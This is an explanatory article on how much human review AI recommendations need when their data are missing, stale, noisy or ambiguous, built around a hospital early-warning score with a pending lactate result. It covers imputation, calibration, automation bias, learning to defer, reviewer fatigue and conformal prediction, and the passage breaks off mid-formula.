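# How much human oversight AI recommendations need when the data behind them are uncertain, missing or ambiguous

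## Kinds of information gap and kinds of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor and judge what an AI system produces and can step in when it is wrong. In hospitals, welfare offices and banks, the system often only makes a recommendation, such as a risk score, a likely diagnosis or a yes or no on an application, and a member of staff decides. The data behind the recommendation are rarely complete. A test result may not have arrived, an address may be three years old, or a request may have two plausible meanings. Researchers in several fields study how much weight people should give a recommendation when its data have such defects, and how much they should check before acting on it.

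For example, early warning scores on hospital wards use pulse, breathing, blood pressure and similar readings to estimate the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. A worried doctor may also order a lactate test, because lactate in the blood rises when tissues get too little blood. On an ordinary ward, the result can take several hours. *Mind the Gap*, an article on wearable lactate monitors, describes how staff must order the test, find someone trained to draw blood, send the sample to the laboratory and get the number back to whoever makes the decision. Meanwhile, the software keeps computing the score with the lactate field empty.

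That empty field is an *information gap*, meaning anything relevant to a decision that the AI's input lacks, holds in outdated form, or leaves open to more than one reading. Many models cannot run on an empty field, so designers use *imputation*, filling the missing input with an estimated value. VC-MAES, an early warning score built on deep learning, enters a normal value by default, on the reasoning that doctors order the test when something looks wrong, so a missing test suggests that nothing did. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025), a study of 6,039 patients at one South Korean center, supports this reasoning. Lactate was missing for 83% of the patients who stayed stable and for 7% of those who deteriorated. The mix of wards may partly explain the difference, since two-thirds of the stable patients were in obstetrics and gynecology and 95% of those who deteriorated were in internal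 medicine.

The same researchers then tried more elaborate ways of filling in missing laboratory results. They measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. That chance was 0.918 when they filled the gaps with normal values. It fell to 0.883 when they used random values drawn from around the observed averages, and to 0.827 when they used a standard statistical method that estimates what each test would have shown. Both were worse than leaving the laboratory tests out altogether (0.896). *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* describes a similar score at Duke University Hospital. Its designers also expected missing tests to carry information, because clinicians there order tests only when they see a need.

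A normal value can therefore be a good guess for the ward on average but a bad one for a patient whose doctor is waiting for the result. Software that treats a pending test like one nobody ordered takes the missing result as a sign that the patient is well, when the order suggests that the doctor is worried. If the screen shows "lactate pending, normal value assumed", this is a *declared gap*, one that the system detects and reports. A *hidden gap* is one that neither the system nor its user notices. Silent imputation produces hidden gaps whenever the user forgets, or never knew, that a result was outstanding.

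### Five ways an input can fall short

Missing inputs are the easiest gap to detect, provided that the model has a field for them. If a patient's test result is missing, the remedy is to run the test, because records of other patients would not supply the result. If the model has no field for a fact, no blank shows up, so the software cannot report that the fact is missing. For example, a nurse at the bedside may see that the patient has turned gray and confused, when the model has no field for either change. Facts about the case that the person has and the AI lacks are called *private information*.

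Outdated inputs look complete. For example, the software might carry forward yesterday's lactate level, which was correct when the laboratory reported it. Only a new sample would show that the level has changed. The software can flag the value as old only if the value has a time stamp and someone has decided how old is too old. That limit should be shorter for lactate than for blood type.

Noise is measurement error, as when a finger sensor slips. Repeating the measurement usually helps. Software can allow for an instrument's typical error, but it can seldom detect that a particular reading is wrong unless it conflicts with others. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that as the error in one input grows, a model relies more on related inputs, until the noisy one might as well be missing. They also discuss errors in the recorded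 outcomes a model learns from. If reviewers mislabeled some past patients as stable, adding more records with the same fault will not remove the bias. The errors would cancel out only if false positives and false negatives were equally likely for every combination of inputs.

*Ambiguity* means that the available data or instructions support several reasonable readings. (Decision theorists use the word for unknown probabilities, which is a different problem.) For example, a doctor who types "Can she go?" may mean home or down to the scanner. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and they cite a finding that such ambiguities affect 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries. They argue that more training data cannot resolve the ambiguity, since the missing information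 is in the user's head. The system can ask the user, who may know the answer, but it must first detect that a second reading exists. A single confidence figure may not distinguish ambiguity from other kinds of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates two reasons why a shopping agent might be unsure. It may face many similar products, which calls for caution, or the user may have asked for "a shirt" with no size or color, which calls for a question.

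Finally, a case can be unlike any in the system's training data even when every input is present, current and accurate. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, many were using a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of inpatients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Records of the new disease would have helped, but hardly any existed yet. Software can compare incoming cases with its training data and flag those that differ, but only if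 its developers build in that check. At the University of Michigan, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses complained that there were too many.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Nobody could say for certain which patients will deteriorate, even with every test on file. Uncertainty is *reducible* (epistemic) if more data or a better model would remove it, and *irreducible* (aleatoric) if chance remains whatever anyone knows. The boundary between the two depends on what people measure. Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who knew a die's starting position and every rotation could predict the number, even though a die roll is the textbook example of pure chance.

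They give a formula for the effect of a missing input. Let *x* stand for what the record holds, here the vital signs, *Z* for the missing lactate and *Y* for the outcome. The uncertainty about *Y*, measured as variance, splits in two:

Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | x, Z) ] + E[ (E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x))² ]

The outer averages are taken over the lactate values that patients with these vital signs might have. The first term is the average uncertainty that would remain after the test, and the second is the uncertainty the test would remove.

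In an invented example, one in five patients with identical vital signs has high lactate and a 40% risk of deteriorating, while the rest have normal lactate and a 5% risk. Without the lactate test, the best possible score gives every patient the average risk, 12%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the total is about 0.106, and the test would remove only 0.020 of it on average. For patients with high lactate, the variance rises to 0.24. Gruber and colleagues note more generally that a model that lacks a variable can understate the uncertainty for some cases. A doctor who gets a high result is less sure than before what will happen, but has a much better reason to act. Reducing uncertainty and improving a decision are therefore separate goals, although they often go together.

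Whether an uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the time available. The uncertainty from a pending lactate result is effectively irreducible if the doctor must act this minute, but not if the doctor can wait two hours. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, where a follow-up question can reduce an uncertainty that seemed irreducible. They agree with an older argument from engineering that the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" mainly record which uncertainties the modeler intends to reduce. Software can't reliably separate the two kinds either. In one comparison they cite, covering a wide range of methods, estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information. A display that labels an uncertainty as reducible therefore deserves some suspicion.

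### Confidence, trust and reliance

A system's stated confidence can itself be wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. To measure calibration error, analysts group cases by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a system claims 90% confidence in 100 cases and gets 80 right, then claims 60% in another 100 and gets 60 right. The differences are 0.10 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.05.

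A well-calibrated score can still be useless. Of the 6,039 South Korean patients, 217 deteriorated, so a program that gave all 6,039 a risk of 3.6% would have had no calibration error, but the staff could not have used it to decide whom to check. Calibration is also an average, so a score can be well calibrated over the whole ward but very inaccurate for the few patients whose tests are pending.

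*Trust* is an attitude toward the system, while *reliance* is the act of following its recommendation. A doctor may distrust a recommendation and follow it anyway because the ward is full and overriding it takes a written explanation. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People rely on AI both too much and too little, and the better-known failure is *automation bias*, accepting machine advice without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends, among other safeguards, showing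 users how confident the system is. That could help when a gap in the data is declared, but when the gap is hidden, the confidence figure is based on the same faulty input as the recommendation.

Pairing a person with an AI is meant to achieve *complementarity*, where the two together do better than either alone. The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that combined systems are inherently superior, because people may struggle to interpret the output, defer to it too readily, or hesitate to override it in case it turns out to be right.

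### Oversight as a range

The forms of oversight below are ordered from least to most human involvement, with an early warning score as the example. Not all of them require a doctor to approve every score.

| Form of oversight | On the ward | Chance to catch a hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| No review | A low score automatically cancels the next bedside check | None, unless harm reveals it |
| Later audit | Staff compare last month's scores with what happened | Too late for those patients, in time for later ones |
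| Approval before action | A doctor must confirm the cancellation | Good only if the doctor looks beyond the score |
| A question to a person | The software asks whether a lactate result is pending | Poor, since the software must first suspect a gap |
| Joint dialogue | The doctor adds facts, the software recalculates, and both steps repeat | Better, if the doctor mentions what the record lacks |
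| Decision by the person alone | The doctor decides without a score | The AI's gaps no longer matter; the doctor's still do |

Software can also withhold a definite answer on its own. In *abstention*, it gives no answer because the information does not support one, so the screen shows no score until the lactate result arrives. In *deferral*, it passes the case to a person instead of deciding or recommending. That choice depends on comparing the harm from its likely errors with the harm from the person's errors and the time the person would spend. Software can also give a less specific answer. A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the list includes both "stable" and "deteriorating", the doctor can see that the data do not settle which is right.

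Scales of this kind come from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) studied how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. The levels between differ in whether the machine suggests or decides, what information it gives the person, and whether the person may approve or veto. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) turned the scale into a general method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ward score automates most of the first two and leaves the choice to the doctor. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work as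 well as replacing some of it.

Critics object that levels don't show much about how a person and an AI interact. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, report that objection and use a shorter range: automation, augmentation (the AI informs and the person decides) and collaboration (information flows both ways and each round builds on the last). The objection has force on the ward, because the same level, approval before action, covers both a doctor who signs off the score without reading it and one who telephones the laboratory first. Only the second is likely to find out about the lactate.

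Evidence is still needed to settle whether more uncertainty always calls for more human oversight, or only when the person knows or can find out something the system lacks. Irons and colleagues trace to several researchers the common view that the case for keeping a person involved grows stronger as uncertainty rises, and some rubrics for assigning oversight assume it. The argument is that experienced people manage with limited information by using rules of thumb, intuition and memories of earlier cases. They also note, however, that uncertainty makes decisions slower and less accurate for people as well as for machines. If the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, the doctor may have nothing to add. If the lactate result is already in the laboratory's computer, a single query may help more than a long review. If the gap is hidden, the system may report low uncertainty and not alert anyone.

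## When theory says a person should review the case

In decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, human review is one of several options to be compared by expected loss. An option's expected loss is its fixed loss, such as the time it takes, plus the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of making one. By this reasoning, an AI's uncertainty justifies calling a doctor only if the doctor is likely to do better, and by enough to be worth the time spent.

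Suppose an early warning system recommends skipping a patient's next bedside check while the lactate result is missing, and such recommendations are wrong 8% of the time. In this invented example, an error counts as a loss of 100 units for harm to the patient, and a review counts as a loss of 5 units for the doctor's time. Following the recommendation without review has an expected loss of 8 units (8% of 100). If the doctor would be wrong 2% of the time, review has an expected loss of 5 + 2 = 7 units, so it is slightly better. If the doctor would be wrong 6% of the time, review has an expected loss of 5 + 6 = 11 units, and the hospital does better to follow the recommendation, even though it is just as uncertain.

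In general, let *L* be the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *p*(AI) and *p*(person) the chances that each would be wrong about this case. Review pays when

*p*(AI) × *L* > *c* + *p*(person) × *L*

or, after dividing by *L*, when

*p*(AI) − *p*(person) > *c* / *L*

In the example, *c*/*L* is 5%, so review is worthwhile only if the doctor's error rate is more than five percentage points below the AI's. If the AI is wrong less than 5% of the time, even a perfect doctor can't meet that condition. The stakes matter as much as the uncertainty. If an error causes a loss of only 10 units, *c*/*L* rises to 50%, and following the recommendation at once (expected loss 0.8) is better than any review.

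The formula assigns the same loss to every error, but on a ward an unnecessary check is a much smaller mistake than a missed decline. Giving them different losses can reverse the decision about whether to review. When the AI wrongly recommends skipping a check, the error is always a missed decline. Suppose the weaker doctor misses a decline only 1% of the time and orders an unnecessary check another 5% of the time, with a loss of 10 units each. Review then has an expected loss of 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5, so it is worthwhile after all.

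### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides

This line of research began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied characters corrupted by poor printing or noise in the device. Chow assigned weights in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions and derived the system with the lowest expected risk. In the version that engineers now call Chow's rule, the machine may reject a character instead of classifying it, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, the machine should classify a character only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the study of such rules to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between accuracy and the rejection rate.

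On the ward, a rejection carries a penalty of 5 and an error a penalty of 100, so the AI should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. It is 92% confident, so the case goes to a doctor. But the penalty of 5 covers only the doctor's time, as if the doctor never erred. Adding the doctor's average errors raises it to 7 or 11, depending on the error rate, and lowers the threshold to 93% or 89%. The same threshold still applies to every case, although no doctor is equally good at all of them.

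*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer* to solve this problem. Developers train the AI on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can estimate in each case whether it or the person will do better. The paper proves that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's loss is the same every time. In its example, an AI that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the AI should answer despite its uncertainty.

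Mozannar and Sontag show that when only accuracy counts, the AI should defer exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best guess. They also allow an added penalty for asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as α times the person's error plus a constant β, which gives the ward example when α is 100 and β is 5. The AI has to estimate the person's chance of being right from its own inputs, although the person may have information the AI lacks, and Mozannar and Sontag consider this the hard part. On the ward, the AI cannot see that a patient has turned gray, but it could learn that doctors have usually been right about patients with a certain pattern of vital signs.

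*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why a doctor might do better than a model on some cases and worse on others, including private information. People also draw on a lifetime of varied experience and on beliefs about causes, while a model may draw on far more examples of one narrow task. The model may also be designed for a different goal than the doctor's. The paper cites a hospital tool that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. In such a case, an error rate measured against costs would be the wrong number to use in the formula.

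Most of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated reviewers. In one test, Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend, with a second model standing in for the human decision-maker. They gave the second model an extra fact, whether the defendant had reoffended violently. Then, for defendants below the average age, they reversed each of its answers with 30% probability, which left it less accurate overall than the AI. The best combinations of the two still outperformed either one alone, because the AI learned to defer more often on older defendants and less often on younger ones. But the simulated person had an unrealistic advantage, because the extra fact revealed the answer for everyone who had reoffended violently.

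In a test with photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and ships, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person more realistically by drawing from the answers of fifty online workers per picture. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.2% for the simulated person alone and 95.1% for a system that estimated the AI's and the person's confidence separately. But the combined system sent 48% of the pictures to the person, while the system with separate estimates sent only 21%. If each error added 100 to the loss and each review added 5, as in the ward example, the combined system would have an average loss of about 6.1 per picture and the other about 5.9. The test did not count the person's time as a loss. If it had, the developers could have trained the system to ask less often.

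### Getting the missing information first

Review is only one way to lower the chance of error. Suppose ordering the missing lactate test adds 3 units of loss and, with the result, the AI would be wrong 1% of the time. Ordering the test and then following the AI has an expected loss of 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than the expected loss with either doctor.

| Option | Expected loss if an error costs 100 | If an error costs 10 |
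|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation at once | 8 | 0.8 |
| Review by a doctor who is wrong 2% of the time | 7 | 5.2 |
| Review by a doctor who is wrong 6% of the time | 11 | 5.6 |
| Order the test, then follow the AI | 4 | 3.1 |

The engineer Ronald Howard set out the general principle in 1966. The *value of information* is the expected loss of the best option without the information, minus the expected loss with it, excluding the cost of the information. Howard's example was a company deciding how much to pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract. On the ward with the better doctor, the best option without the test has an expected loss of 7. With the test result, the expected loss falls to 1, so the test is worth 6 and costs 3.

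The clairvoyant is useful because no real source of information can be worth more than a perfect one. If an error causes a loss of 10 units, perfect knowledge of the patient's future would save at most 0.8 units. The hospital can therefore rule out a test that costs 3 units without knowing how accurate it is.

Information has value only if it could change what someone does. Of 100 patients like this one, the AI gives the wrong recommendation for 8. If the test never raises a false alarm, it changes the recommendation for 7 of those 8. The other 93 recommendations stay the same, so all of the test's value comes from those 7. If the nurses would check every patient regardless of the lactate level, the test would have no value for this decision, however much uncertainty it removed.

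This is a reason to look for data before asking anyone to decide. Once the result is in, the AI's error rate is 1%, well below the 5% needed to justify calling even a perfect doctor. The same calculation applies to ambiguous requests. A question that takes half a unit of a doctor's attention is worth asking if it lowers the chance of error by more than half a percentage point. When a doctor types "Can she go?", asking "Where?" takes much less of the doctor's time than asking for a full review.

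Delay can change which option is best. If the result takes two hours and each hour of waiting adds 2 units of expected harm, the test option's expected harm rises to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The better doctor, at 7, is then the best choice if that doctor can decide immediately. If the missing fact is private information, such as a patient's confusion, a nurse can supply it without taking over the decision.

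### Ranking cases when reviewers are short of time

So far, any case could be reviewed at a cost of 5 units. In practice, a ward may have one doctor with time for only a few reviews an hour, so the hospital has to choose which cases to review. Chow's 1957 paper considered a version of this problem, which was how to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Under Chow's rule, though, the machine would reject the cases where its predictions are least certain.

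*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that a different order is best when a person will decide the selected cases. Cases are ranked by the AI's expected loss minus the person's, and those with the largest differences go to people until the budget runs out. The table below applies this to five invented patients, with each error again counted as a loss of 100 units. Patient D is the case from the earlier example.

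| Patient | AI wrong | Doctor wrong | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| C | 12% | 3% | 9 |
| D | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| E | 3% | 4% | −1 |

If the doctor has time for two reviews, reviewing the patients the AI is least sure about, A and B, saves 14 units. Reviewing those with the highest expected savings, B and C, saves 21. The AI is most uncertain about A, but so is the doctor, perhaps because the outcome depends mostly on chance.

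Patient D misses out, even though a review would save 6, more than the 5 originally needed to justify one. Reviewing D would now displace a review that saves 9, so the minimum saving that justifies a review has risen. The threshold in Okati and colleagues' theorem acts as this higher minimum. Because it depends on the overall mix of cases, a hospital could estimate it from past records and apply it to each patient on arrival, without waiting for a full list to rank. The threshold never falls below zero, so even a doctor with time for all five reviews should leave E to the AI, since a review would make the expected result worse.

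The simple ranking assumes that every review takes equally long. If some take much longer, the hospital should rank cases by the saving per minute. It should also account for how serious an error would be for each patient. If an error about A meant a loss of 1,000 units, a difference of two percentage points would save 20 units and put A ahead of B.

The theorem is harder to apply to new cases than to training data. Okati and colleagues can calculate the differences on training data, where they have both the correct answers and the people's answers. For a new patient nobody has either, so they train a second model to predict which cases belong in the reviewed group, and the quality of the ranking is limited by the quality of those predictions.

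They also show that an AI trained to handle every case alone can be a poor choice for shared work, because some of its training goes into cases that people will take anyway instead of improving its performance on the rest. An AI trained for shared work might therefore do worse on the cases meant for people, which would be dangerous if the doctor were too busy to take them.

### Where the assumptions break down

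These calculations assume that the error rates are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and an AI's stated confidence may be wrong. In the example, a small error would change the decision. If the AI reported a 6% chance of error when the real figure was 8%, the comparison would be 6 against 7 instead of 8 against 7, and nobody would call the doctor.

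The hospital also needs the doctor's error rate on cases like this one, where the lactate is missing. The doctor's average over all cases could greatly understate it. A doctor who reads the same record also lacks the lactate value, so its absence may make both the doctor and the AI less accurate. The argument for review then depends on the doctor having information the AI doesn't have, or being able to find out more.

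Learning to defer also assumes that either the AI or the person decides alone. Rastogi and colleagues distinguish this from arrangements in which the two exchange information. A doctor who must approve a recommendation has usually seen it, so automation bias can affect the review. The formula should then use the error rate of doctors who have seen the AI's advice, which may be higher or lower than their rate without it.

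When a person combines the AI's view with their own, it also matters whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who has to predict a number and can see the AI's prediction, but does not know how closely such predictions track the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's predictions track the truth to some minimum degree, the person can give the AI's prediction a small weight and be sure of doing better on average than without it. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough and the person's own judgment is poor enough to make up for the overlap.

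Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently remove it. A missing lactate result could similarly lead a doctor and an AI to underestimate the same patient's risk.

The formula also evaluates each case separately, as if reviewing one patient had no effect on the others. That assumption fails if many cases become uncertain at once, as they might when the laboratory's computer goes down. It can also fail on an ordinary day, because reviewers get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients fell from 78% to 66% as they read 100 mammograms in a row. *Learning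 to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Even slight fatigue can change whether the doctor on the ward should review a case. Suppose the better doctor starts with an error rate of 2%, and each review adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of every later one. After ten reviews the doctor is wrong 3% of the time, and another review has an expected loss of 5 + 3 = 8, no better than following the AI. Early reviews are also less worthwhile, because they tire the doctor for later ones. If ten more will follow, the first review adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit to their total expected loss, which cancels its advantage over following the AI. The doctor should save reviews for patients like B.

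Zhang and colleagues built a system that allows for changes in a reviewer's performance by counting how many cases the person has already handled. It learns to maximize accuracy over the whole session while keeping the number of cases it passes to the reviewer within set limits. They tested it on image classification with simulated reviewers and scored each method by its average accuracy over every possible division of the work. With a reviewer who tired quickly, the new system scored 72.4 and the best older method 67.4. With a reviewer who stayed sharp, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8, so assuming constant performance did little harm. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and does not let reviewers recover during a session. A hospital that allows breaks might see a smaller difference.

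Mou and colleagues built a system that allows the reviewer's reliability to vary with time, whatever the cause. It makes the same comparison between person and AI, but uses the person's current chance of being right, which it estimates from the time and from recent results. They tested it on photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real online workers. Accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a system that assumed fixed reliability. When they replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The system also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test the researchers exaggerated the reviewer's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

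A system of this kind gives people fewer cases as they tire, even though the AI is no more accurate than before. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight when the AI is wrong, and they want experts to remain able to override it. The system also estimates a person's reliability only from the cases it defers to them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it gets no evidence that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

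## When the AI's stated confidence may itself be wrong

To decide whether a review is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know how likely the AI is to be wrong, and that estimate often comes from the AI itself. If an input is missing, the estimate can be far off without looking unusual.

Suppose an early warning score alerts a doctor when a patient's risk of deteriorating reaches 30%. One patient's lactate result is missing, so the software enters the average value, computes a risk of 20% and sends no alert. The patient's lactate is equally likely to be low, which would mean a risk of 3%, or high, which would mean a risk of 65%. The average of those risks is 34%, so the software should have alerted the doctor.

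The mistake was to average the input instead of the risk. In logistic regression, a common method for clinical scores, each step up in an input multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor. A 3% risk means odds of about 0.03 to 1, and a 65% risk means about 1.86 to 1. The midpoint on a multiplying scale is 0.24 to 1, or a risk of 19%, so the average lactate value gives roughly 20%. A high result would raise that figure by 45 points, while a low one would lower it by only 17. For sicker patients, the risk curve flattens and averaging the input overstates the risk instead of understating it. If the two possible risks were 35% and 97%, the average lactate value would give about 80%, but the average risk would be 66%.

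### Filling the gap more than once

*Multiple imputation* fills in the missing value several times with different plausible values, runs the model on each and combines the predictions. With ten draws, five low and five high, the average risk is 34% and the doctor gets the alert. The draws also show that the risk could be 3% or 65%, so the doctor knows that the missing result is worth obtaining.

Septiandri, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative analysis and imputation of multiple data streams via deep Gaussian processes*, apply the idea to children in intensive care, where monitors track carbon dioxide continuously but other measurements require a blood sample. If draw *i* gives a prediction μᵢ with variance σᵢ², they combine *N* draws as follows:

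μ = (1/N) Σ μᵢ

σ² = (1/N) Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ²) − μ²

In the lactate example, the variance within a draw averages 0.128, and the formula gives a total variance of 0.224. The difference of 0.096 comes from disagreement between the draws and is the reducible part. Filling in a single value makes that part zero, as if the hospital had already run the test.

Septiandri and colleagues tested their method on 14 intensive care stays by hiding some known measurements and then estimating them. The method did better than both carrying the last value forward and a standard form of multiple imputation that ignores how measurements change over time. Fourteen stays are too few to show how it would perform across hospitals.

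### Tests that are missing for a reason

The draws are only as good as the assumed chance of each value, and that chance depends on why the result is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. In the first, the reason has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tube. In the second, the reason is in the record, as when nurses order lactate only if the recorded pulse is fast. In the third, the reason is not recorded, as when a doctor skips the test because the patient looks well. Standard multiple imputation works in the first two cases because tested and untested patients with the same recorded values are alike. In the third case they differ, because the doctor acted on something that is not in the record.

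Suppose 5% of the patients who weren't tested because they looked well have high lactate. Their average risk is then about 6%. Among patients whose doctor has ordered the test and is waiting for the result, perhaps 80% have high lactate, so their average risk is 53%. Software that assumes high and normal lactate are equally likely puts the risk at 34% for both groups. It therefore sends needless alerts for patients who looked well and understates the danger to those whose doctors were worried.

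A designer can instead add a flag for the missing result so that the model can learn what its absence usually means. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients to show the strength and weakness of this approach. About half lacked a test result, and whether they had one depended partly on an unrecorded risk factor. The model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it 69.9% of the time when missing results were flagged and filled in with the average, but only 66.3% of the time when it had complete results and no flag. The flagged version did better because the flag carried information about the unrecorded risk factor.

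Groenwold then applied the same model to new patients whose results were missing purely at random, and the figure fell to 0.541, little better than chance. Drawing a plausible value for each missing result had done worse at first (0.622) but now reached 0.663. When every new patient had the test, the model with the flag overestimated risk by about ten percentage points on average, because the tested patients in its training data were sicker than the rest.

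The score itself can cause such a change. If doctors learn that a heart-risk score uses cholesterol, they may order the test for more patients, so a missing result would no longer mean that the doctor thought the risk was low. Groenwold suggests that this is more likely with a paper chart that lists its inputs than with software that computes the score in the background. This complicates oversight because showing doctors what the model uses could make the model less accurate.

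Filling in missing values more accurately does not necessarily improve predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, removed between 10% and 90% of the values from three clinical datasets and compared eight ways of filling them in. The methods that came closest to the true values did not reliably give the best predictions of who survived. Flagging which values were missing improved predictions a little, but not consistently. Predictions suffered most when the gaps were in the most informative inputs, even if the average error in the filled-in values was moderate. The researchers created the gaps by formula and caution that this may not reflect how doctors choose which tests to order.

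### Checking the model against past cases

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's performance on past cases to build a prediction set, a list of possible answers, without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three causes of breathlessness (pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung), and a hospital wants lists that contain the right cause 80% of the time.

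1. The hospital takes nine past patients whose diagnosis it now knows and whose records the developers did not use for training.
2. Each patient gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. If the model gave it 95%, the score is 0.05. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. The hospital multiplies 80% by the number of past patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60.
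4. For a new patient, the software lists every cause that would score 0.60 or less, meaning every cause with a probability of at least 40%.

If a patient's probabilities are 48% for pneumonia, 42% for heart failure and 10% for a clot, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If pneumonia has 85%, it is the only cause on the list. If the probabilities of the three causes are 38%, 32% and 30%, the list is empty, a sign that the model is less sure than usual. If the hospital wanted 90% instead of 80%, the cutoff would be the ninth score, 0.90, and the first patient's list would include all three causes.

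The guarantee depends on an assumption called *exchangeability*, which means that the past and new patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Eight of the ten places are at or below the cutoff, so the list contains the true cause at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is overconfident. An overconfident model gives low probabilities to some causes that turn out to be right, which raises the cutoff and makes the lists longer.

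However, the 80% is an average over many new patients and many possible groups of past patients. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly call the method "personalized". No method can guarantee the same rate for every individual without further assumptions about the data. Suppose a hospital aims for 90% and has 1,000 patients, 100 of them without a lactate result. If the lists are right for 95% of the patients with complete records and 45% of the others, the overall rate is exactly 90%. A doctor who relied on that 90% for a patient without a lactate result would be badly mistaken.

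### How missing inputs and new populations break the guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees a target level of average coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that this guarantee still holds after software fills in missing values, whatever the reason they are missing, provided that past and new cases are exchangeable and the software fills the gaps in both in the same way. The paper also shows that coverage can fall far below the target in cases where the most important input is missing.

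Their formula for a simple linear model explains why. When the model predicts a number, the prediction set is an interval, and the width it needs is proportional to

√(σ² + β²s²)

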